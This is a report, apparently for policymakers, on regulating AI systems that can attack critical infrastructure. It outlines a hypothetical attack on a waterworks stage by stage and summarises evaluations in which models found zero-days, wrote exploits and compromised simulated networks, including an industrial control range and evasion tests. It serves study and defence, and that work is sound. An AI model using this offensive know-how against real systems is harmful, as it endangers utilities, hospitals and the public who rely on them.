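# Regulating AI systems that can attack critical infrastructure: vulnerability discovery and exploit generation as legal triggers

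## What AI systems do in a cyberattack, and how a legal trigger works

Some AI systems can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and use that code to break into computer networks. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to regulate such systems because power stations, waterworks, banks, hospitals and government offices all run on software with flaws in it. A law of this kind has to specify which systems it covers. Legislators can define them by what a model can do, how much computation went into training it, how much damage it has done or might do, or what somebody did with it, and each definition covers a different set of systems.

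A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do something the system's owner did not permit. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to gain access, take control or cause damage. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, because the maker does not know of it or has not repaired it. Attackers often succeed without zero-days, though these get much of the attention in debates about AI and hacking.

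### An attack on a waterworks

Suppose someone wants to cut off a mid-sized town's water supply. The waterworks is invented, but the stages of the attack are typical of real intrusions.

1. *Reconnaissance.* The attacker collects the names of staff and suppliers and the addresses of every machine that the waterworks has put on the internet. Public websites and a scanning tool are enough for this.
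2. *Vulnerability discovery.* One of those machines is a gateway through which engineers log in from home. The attacker gets a copy of its software and finds a mistake in how it handles very long user names. Nobody has reported the mistake, so it is a zero-day.
3. *Exploit generation.* So far a long user name only crashes the gateway. The attacker has to shape the input so that the gateway runs the attacker's commands instead.
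4. *Entry.* The attacker sends the input and is inside. A password that an engineer typed into a fake login page would have opened the same gateway. So would a factory-set password on an exposed login page, or an old, published vulnerability for which the waterworks never installed the fix.
5. *Movement through the office network.* The attacker reaches the machines for email, billing and maintenance planning, and gathers more passwords from them. A new vulnerability can help, but saved passwords and over-generous permissions often suffice.
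6. *Crossing into operational technology.* One engineer's workstation connects both to the office network and to the computers that run the pumps, and her saved login carries the attacker across. Had the waterworks separated the two networks properly, the attacker might have needed a second vulnerability here.
7. *Physical effect.* The attacker stops pumps or changes the chlorine dose. Many industrial controllers obey any well-formed command that reaches them, so the attacker mostly needs knowledge of the plant at this point and seldom another vulnerability.

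Only discovery and exploit generation necessarily involve vulnerabilities, and an attacker who has a working password skips both. A law that covered only models able to find zero-days would therefore miss a model that uses a stolen password to carry out the rest of the attack. An attacker can also skip the whole office phase if the control system itself is on the internet or if they get in through a supplier, according to TechTarget's *ICS kill chain*, an explainer on attacks against industrial control systems (ICS).

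### Three abilities, each with two uses

Current models already perform several of these stages, as Simon, Silverstein and colleagues report in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. But "hacking ability" covers at least three things, and a system can be strong in one and weak in the others.

Automated vulnerability discovery takes a piece of software and produces a description of a flaw in it. The practice predates today's AI. Fuzzers, which feed software malformed input until it fails, have done it for decades with little human direction, but they cannot plan a break-in. A statute that used the phrase "automated vulnerability discovery" without qualification would cover these ordinary testing tools.

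Exploit generation turns a flaw into a working attack. The flaw does not have to be new. When a software maker publishes a fix, comparing the old and new versions shows roughly where the flaw was, and anyone who quickly turns it into an exploit can use it against every customer who has not installed the fix. Generating an exploit can be much harder than finding the flaw, because modern operating systems have defences that reduce many attempted break-ins to crashes.

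An end-to-end attack starts from a network and a goal. Over hours or days, the attacker, human or machine, has to choose a route, back out of dead ends, keep track of which password opens what, and avoid setting off alarms. An attacker can do all of this without a new vulnerability.

Defenders want all three. A software maker that finds a flaw first can repair it before anyone attacks. A working exploit shows which reported flaws attackers can actually use, and the maker can run it again after the repair to check that the flaw is fixed. Companies also pay testers to carry out complete attacks on their networks, to learn whether anyone notices. Technology is called dual-use when the same function serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. According to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G*, Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has warned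 that AI speeds up the discovery, weaponization and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and he counts the use of AI in cyber defence among the three broad areas of his agency's planned work on AI security.

A model may produce the same output for an attacker as for a defender. The difference is whether the target's owner gave permission, which the model often cannot check. A flat ban on models that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits would deprive defenders of them too, which pushes lawmakers toward rules about access, purpose and permission.

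Attackers also gain more than defenders from a newly found flaw. It helps defenders only once someone has written a fix and users have installed it, and until then an attacker can exploit any user who hasn't. The attacker's advantage is greatest in waterworks machinery.

### Why the pumps are different from the office

Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, bills and personnel files. Operational technology (OT) consists of computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. NIST, the US standards institute, counts building automation and transportation systems as OT, along with industrial control systems, and says that all critical infrastructures use OT.

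OT is hard to patch for practical reasons. A pump controller may stay in service for twenty years, longer than its maker supports the software. Installing a fix usually means restarting the controller while the town still needs water. Engineers must first test that the repaired software drives the pump exactly as before, sometimes with the manufacturer's approval, because a bad update can burst a pipe rather than just interrupt office email. In Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity*, Julia O'Toole, founder of the security company MyCena, argues that an OT security programme has to put availability, safety and the environment first. An operator with those priorities will sometimes knowingly leave a vulnerability unpatched for months.

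An attacker who reaches the pumps still may not know how to do damage with them. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) describes an attack on control systems as a campaign that must gain both access and enough information to devise an effect. It divides the campaign into an intrusion and a separate attack on the control system. Process Online's *The control system kill chain* attributes this division to the greater difficulty of attacking such a system. According to a poster from the SANS Institute (2015), the training organisation that published Assante and Lee's paper, an attacker who has completed the intrusion must still develop, test, deliver, install and execute the attack.

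At the waterworks, the intruder sees a screen full of pump labels and numbers. They have to work out which number sets the chlorine dose and in what unit, what level would hurt anyone, and which alarm or mechanical limit would cut in first. If the water tower holds several hours' supply, stopping the pumps for ten minutes changes nothing at the tap. Testing the attack properly would require a copy of the equipment.

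But an attacker's ignorance only partly protects a plant. An intruder who understands nothing about water treatment can still erase the controllers' software or frighten the operators into shutting the plant down. Lee and Assante nevertheless considered industrial control networks more defensible than office networks, if they were well designed. They wrote in 2015 and assumed that attackers would have to learn about a plant slowly. The danger an AI system poses to a waterworks, and not just to its billing department, depends largely on how much of that knowledge the system can supply.

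### What counts as critical infrastructure

Congress wrote the most common US definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, and it is now in 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e). It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" that are so vital to the country that their failure or loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The definition depends entirely on the consequences of failure or loss. It does not list specific systems or set a minimum size or other numerical threshold.

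The list came from the executive branch. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* names sixteen sectors, including chemicals, dams, commercial facilities and the defence industry.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, requires member states to impose security and reporting duties on listed types of organisation, generally once they reach medium size. One annex lists eleven sectors "of high criticality", and another adds seven more, including food, chemicals and postal services. Larger organisations in the first annex are usually "essential entities", and most other covered organisations are "important entities". According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, authorities supervise essential entities before and after a problem arises, but important entities only afterwards.

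| Network | US sector | NIS2 sector, all of high criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Energy, with a separate sector for nuclear reactors | Energy |
| Water | Water and wastewater | Drinking water; waste water |
| Finance | Financial services | Banking; financial market infrastructures |
| Health | Healthcare and public health | Health |
| Government | Government services and facilities | Public administration |

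The rows match less closely than they appear to. NIS2 covers central government bodies of any size, but it covers regional bodies only after a risk assessment and local ones only if the member state chooses to include them. It excludes parliaments, courts, central banks, and public bodies that work in defence, national security or law enforcement. A large American retailer, meanwhile, may belong to the commercial facilities sector, which has no NIS2 counterpart.

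The scope of the US definition has also varied widely in practice. *Critical Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that a national database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and that inspectors found petting zoos and water parks among them. A later priority list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, of which officials placed 88 in the top level. CISA estimates that its planned incident-reporting rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations (Mondaq, *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*), but in November 2026 it chose about 100 companies for priority security talks (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). An AI law that refers to attacks on "critical infrastructure" without further detail could mean any of these groups.

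### The parts of a legal trigger

A legal trigger is a fact that brings a legal duty, restriction or penalty into force. For example, where the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour, driving faster than that triggers a fine. A police officer measures the speed with a radar gun, and an ambulance on an emergency call is exempt. Laws on AI and cyberattacks use four kinds of fact as triggers, and each has a parallel in road law.

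A capability trigger depends on what a model can do when tested. The law treats mopeds similarly. If a moped runs faster on a test bench than the law allows for mopeds, it counts as a motorcycle and the rider needs a different licence. A model's result depends partly on how it is tested. It may fail at a break-in when it can only answer in text, but succeed once testers give it a harness, which is software that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts.

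A compute trigger depends on how much computation the developer used to train the model. An official can check this figure from the developer's records without testing the model, but it predicts capability only roughly, and a capable model trained with less computation can fall below the threshold. Statutes use training compute to define a "frontier model", one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

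A harm trigger imposes a legal duty when damage has occurred or is foreseeable. For example, a driver who injures someone must stop and report the collision, but a driver who only scratches his own bumper doesn't have to. A trigger based on foreseeable damage is like the duty to close a bridge that engineers expect to fail. Damage that has already occurred is easier to prove, but a rule that waits for it can't prevent it. Relying on foreseeable damage allows earlier action but leads to disputes over the forecast.

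A conduct trigger depends on what a person or system did, such as entering a computer without permission. The act need not cause harm, just as running a red light is an offence even at an empty junction. Having the capability to commit the act is not enough, so a conduct rule would not apply to someone who only owns a very fast car.

Legislators can combine a measurable threshold with a test of foreseeable harm. NIS2 starts with an organisation's size, which is easy to check in its accounts. It also covers smaller organisations of the listed types, such as some waterworks, if disruption of their service could have a significant impact on public safety, security or health.

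Any such rule, including each of the laws and orders discussed below, can be analyzed by asking what triggers it, who measures the trigger, what follows, and who is exempt. The planned US incident-reporting rule shows how these questions apply. CISA proposed it in April 2024 under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, and in September 2026 Mondaq still described the final version as due that autumn.

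- What sets it off? An organisation that the rule covers suffers a cyber incident of the kind the rule describes, or pays a ransom.
- Who measures it? In the first place the organisation itself, which has to work out its own sector. The sector boundaries overlap, and an organisation that wrongly concludes it is outside the rule may face penalties for failing to report.
- What follows? A report to CISA within 72 hours of an incident, or within 24 hours of a ransom payment.
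- Who is exempt? Small businesses, unless they meet a criterion specific to their sector. The communications sector has no exemption for size.

The answer to the second question can change what the words mean in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that judges apply one definition of critical infrastructure when they sentence people for computer crimes, while the Secretary of Energy has full discretion over another during a declared grid emergency. With AI models, measurement is the harder problem. A regulator can find a waterworks' headcount in its accounts, but a model's ability to attack that waterworks becomes apparent only when someone builds a test for it or uses the model in an attack.

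## Claude Mythos Preview and its successors: finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), writing for the company in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, said the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. There is strong evidence that it was much better than earlier models at generating exploits, but whether it was also much better at discovering vulnerabilities is still disputed. A legal definition that named only discovery might therefore not separate it from its predecessors.

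Anthropic did not train the model for hacking, and says the skills came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone. A law aimed at models built for attack would therefore not have covered it.

### How Anthropic looked for flaws

Researchers used a simple harness. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to test for them, and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out the trivial reports.

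Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. It took a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that testers have fuzzed for years, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' machines separate, but failed to write a working exploit for it. None of these three flaws gave an attacker control of a machine.

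Carlini and colleagues said they had thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the industry's scale. Contractors checked 198 of the reports by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest and instead published hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Until then, outsiders could examine the few patched flaws but could not verify the total.

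### From a flaw to an exploit

The clearest test of exploit generation used flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model, had found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' JavaScript. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since repaired them. Anthropic asked each model to write working exploits for these flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

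The older model had already found the vulnerabilities used in this test, so the difference between the models is in exploitation. But the test covers only one component of a browser, and an attacker who controls that component still has to escape the browser's sandbox. Carlini and colleagues report one separate case in which Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox by chaining four vulnerabilities.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in an internal test on about a thousand open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). It ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst failure the model could cause from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program's execution. Mythos Preview caused 595 failures at the two lowest grades, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also caused ten grade 5 failures, all on fully patched software, while Opus 4.6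 caused none.

In another experiment, Anthropic started from 21 published patches for the core of Windows, and Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits from patches after the company switched off their safeguards. Exploits built from patches are the threat that matters most to a waterworks that waits months to install a fix.

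In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attack chains than about its ability to find them, and that this was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the release. Users' skill also mattered less than before. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning.

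### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, and its name can mislead readers about what it measures. CyberGym, probably the best-known benchmark in this field, contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities. The model receives a description of a vulnerability and must produce an input that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired version. The test shows little about a model's ability to discover vulnerabilities, because the description is provided. The required crash also falls well short of a usable exploit.

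In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the CyberGym benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic later revised the Opus 4.6 score to 74%. By June, the research institute Epoch AI considered CyberGym essentially exhausted, because some of its task descriptions are vague enough to limit the achievable score and the best models were already close to that limit.

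Scores on CVE-Bench also rose. The benchmark consists of 40 web applications with known flaws, and the model has to achieve one of eight kinds of harm, such as reading protected files. The best systems scored 13% in 2025, and less than a year later OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, a post by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. OpenAI runs only 34 of the 40 applications, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to doubt that performance improved.

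Even the best models still score below the maximum on two newer benchmarks. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and awards points for progress through 16 steps, the last of which is running the attacker's own code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, by the economist Thomas Mosk (2026), lists the scores: 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, switches off standard defences, and gives credit only for running the attacker's code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. The benchmark's developers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws permit such an exploit.

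The harness affects these results. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of the ExploitBench ladder on 21 of the 41 tasks in at least one of several runs. On some of those tasks, it succeeded in the basic set-up but failed when the harness prompted it to keep going.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some commentators had called the two models equal, partly because testers had first examined an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. A rule that names a model would therefore also have to specify the version.

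Epoch AI could not do the same for discovery, because the best models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark it found for finding flaws in source code. The closest substitute was Anthropic's own crash test, which mixes discovery with exploitation. Claude Mythos 5, the successor released in June, caused a crash in 80% of cases, against 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests such as exploit development.

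### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Members could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it admitted roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Independent researchers got no access at the launch, and Anthropic's terms already excluded Chinese and Russian companies. Mosk compares these limits on access to an export control set by a private firm.

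In its progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it published the numbers at each stage for these projects.

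| Serious flaws in open-source projects, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Nobody had checked some of the reported flaws, because certain maintainers asked for the raw findings. Of the checked flaws, 91% were real but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. That 62% agreement on severity was lower than the 89% in April, though the samples may have differed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough. Anthropic pointed out that most of the usual 90-day repair period had not yet passed. In June, it said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

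Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice, and its "reveal" dates did not match the days on which entries became public. VulnCheck still called AI tools such as Claude very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

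Mosk's study used the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities, known as CVEs, instead of the ledger. It compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or some 36 more per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their former number, and flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. Software makers did not become slower at fixing the flaws in Mosk's data, but the data included only disclosed flaws, and most of the ten thousand were still secret.

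### How much of the discovery was new?

Schneier says that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Considerable evidence supports him. Before Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. According to CERT-EU, a system built by the startup AISLE found all twelve vulnerabilities in a coordinated January 2026 release for OpenSSL, a heavily audited encryption library. CERT-EU had also found exploitable flaws in real applications using a testing system it built on public models. AISLE later claimed that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw that someone has already pointed out is easier than finding it in a large program.

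Perhaps the best natural experiment comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was more advanced than the earlier tools. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no new classes of flaw.

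Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms cannot rule this out, because those firms lacked all of Anthropic's models, including the older ones. When he compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms up to May, the relative rise was only about 40%, and the estimate was less certain.

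The sceptics' case is weaker than it may seem. Mosk found that flaws which no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, increased about as much as flaws that show themselves in a crash, which is hard to explain if the rise came only from easy bugs. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Both save human labour, which is the scarce resource. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, suspended submissions to one of them in April after AI-generated reports overwhelmed the people who check and repair flaws.

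The need for human checking also offers little protection against attackers, because an attacker needs only one exploit that works, as CERT-EU observes, while a defender has to assess every report and repair every real flaw correctly. The doubts about discovery do not affect the Firefox result, since both models there worked on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose server language outsiders can identify, including many government sites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Mother Jones, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that researchers had noted this general type of flaw decades earlier but considered it too difficult to exploit. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known of these two flaws since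 at least 2024, but the proposed fixes had drawbacks and work on them stalled. The foundation later called the delay a structural failure, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026).

On 30 July the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools at the foundation's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that one of Calif's researchers found a usable vulnerability on 11 August. He used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. OpenAI's own researchers also found the vulnerability, though accounts differ on whether they did so that day or later. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, found both flaws independently.

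Calif's researchers combined the AI models with human expertise. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a digest of reports by WIRED and the *Guardian*, quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Austin, as warning that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Several teams nevertheless reached the same result within months, after human experts had for years judged the weakness impractical to exploit. The flaws had been zero-days throughout, since no fix existed, but no one could exploit them until August.

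The repair took about ten weeks and required major changes to the core of PHP. The maintainers planned the release for 22 October but moved it to 21 October after details leaked. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, saw thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and soon millions.

Reports conflict on how many of the attempted attacks succeeded. Amazon's threat analysts said that attackers were broadly exploiting the flaw. By 24 October the PHP Foundation had seen no successful exploitation, and Austin thought that exploitation did not yet look widespread. Most of the disruption to governments came from their own precautions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly to install updates. Legislators writing a harm trigger would have to decide whether disruption caused by precautions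 counts as harm.

Many sites had no official update to install. The fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and newer, while 27% of PHP sites ran version 7 and 7.7% ran version 5, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. Unofficial patches for some older versions began to appear the same day.

Restricting Mythos Preview did not prevent any of this, because the researchers used models that other companies had already released. Ordinary users might not have got the same help from those models. Mosk explains that OpenAI limits risky cyber work in its public models and reserves less restricted versions for vetted security professionals.

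### Counting vulnerabilities and counting attacks

The public register of vulnerabilities grew very quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly totals for every organisation that reports to the register. The register gained 1,718 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in October 2025 and 8,491 in October 2026, almost five times as many. In a narrower count of 21 major software makers and open-source projects, Epoch AI found about 1,550 serious flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of roughly 490 before the Mythos announcement.

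Google's threat analysts found a smaller rise, with the monthly rate of disclosures doubling during the year, and attributed it to AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The same newsletter reports that Microsoft issued its largest update in October, with more than 1,400 fixes, many apparently for flaws found with Claude's help. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute noted that Microsoft's July update covered 622 vulnerabilities, two of which attackers were already exploiting.

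These counts include only flaws that have been disclosed, sometimes months after their discovery, and omit those that their finders keep secret. They also depend on reporting habits. When the Linux project began to register thousands of minor repairs in 2024, for example, its total jumped although the security of its software had not changed. The count also rises when more people search for flaws, whatever tools they use. Epoch AI acknowledges these problems. Above all, a repaired flaw adds one to the total whether or not an attacker ever knew of it.

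Mosk examined attacks separately, using two catalogues of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited just under 2% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within three months of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by about two thirds relative to large non-Chinese firms, while the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. The share fell because attackers were not using most of the additional flaws. Published exploit code kept pace with disclosures, rising by about two thirds.

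He treats the result as suggestive. Exploited flaws are so rare that he can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate rise. The catalogues record when somebody noticed an attack, which may be long after it began. The attackers in his data had no access to Mythos Preview, so the study cannot show what would happen if they did. He also could not see when users installed the fixes, so a flaw that the vendor has fixed may still be open at a waterworks.

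## Test networks: can a model run a complete attack?

An exploit can get an attacker through the waterworks' gateway, but the attacker must still get through several more machines to reach the pumps. Exploit benchmarks do not cover these later steps, so evaluators test them on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. In April 2026, the best model took over a small, poorly defended range in three of ten attempts. By December, two models had taken over a much better protected range in every attempt they completed. But none of these ranges had human defenders trying to stop the model, and there is much less evidence about industrial equipment than about office networks.

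### How AISI builds and scores a range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published some of the most detailed results. Its experts set up a network of simulated computers and plant a chain of vulnerabilities in it, so that exploiting each one lets the model reach the next. The model starts with access to the network, as if it had already got past the waterworks' gateway. It then works without human help until it finishes or reaches its limit, usually 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

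AISI normally gives each model ten attempts, and reports the average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks. A model that always got stuck just before the end would have a high average but no complete attacks, although it might already control machines on which it could do serious damage.

AISI has tested more models on "The Last Ones" than on any other range. Its 32 steps run from reconnaissance to control of a whole company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network has about 20 machines in four sections.

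Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and in April became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. AISI reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times out of ten and GPT-5.5 three times. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's partners also received the newer version.

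By August, four publicly released closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had finished the range. The best finished it in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in one of ten. These figures come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI.

The range is easier to attack than a real network because nobody monitors it and it has no defensive software. A model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms elsewhere, and the builders have made sure that a route to the goal exists. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. A small waterworks may also have nobody monitoring its network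 at night, so this limit is less reassuring for it than for a large bank.

### Zero Energy, a range without a planted route

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The company manages its office, administrative and research computers separately. It signs or encrypts internal traffic, keeps a special workstation for administrators, and runs software on its machines that detects and blocks attacks. The model had a network connection but no password. It had to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research computers, which would give it control of them.

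The builders did not plant a route to that goal, and AISI told the models only the objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

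GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

An error in the router's settings made the task easier by letting the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. Defensive software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. The company used no cloud services, which is unusual today.

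Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

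The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, also found a large improvement when it gave GPT-6 Astra ten long attack scenarios. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on separate tests of evasion, the two models scored almost the same, at 52% and 51%. If evasion has hardly improved, tests without defenders probably exaggerate how much more dangerous the newer model is to an organisation that monitors its network closely.

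Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, although AISI calls Zero Energy hardened. These findings are compatible because a network can have strong protections and still lack some standard ones, as Zero Energy did. But a law that used the word "hardened" would have to list the protections required.

### Tests on industrial systems

Zero Energy has no pumps or valves. AISI's range for operational technology is "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it. It got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI warned that the failure did not show the model to be bad at such attacks. In May, the newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts,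 the first time any model had done so.

Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet the same version of Mythos Preview completed it half as often. The builders of each test range decide what counts as a step, so a legal threshold such as "twenty steps" would be meaningless unless it named the range. Three successes on one simulated plant show that a model can sometimes cross from office computers into industrial ones, but not how often it would do so in plants with other equipment.

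The security company Frenos ran a broader but less demanding evaluation. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos put ten models through nearly 17,000 tests. In 2,520 of these, the model had to draw up a complete plan of attack against an industrial system, such as the software that monitors water treatment.

| Models in the Frenos study | Successful attack plans |
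|---|---|
| Best three | roughly 90% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models wrote about 250 plans each on average, so chance explains little of the gap between 90% and 36%. But they only wrote plans and did not attack anything. Frenos also gave them information about the targets. A real intruder at the waterworks would have to gather much of this information first and then make the plan work on the actual equipment.

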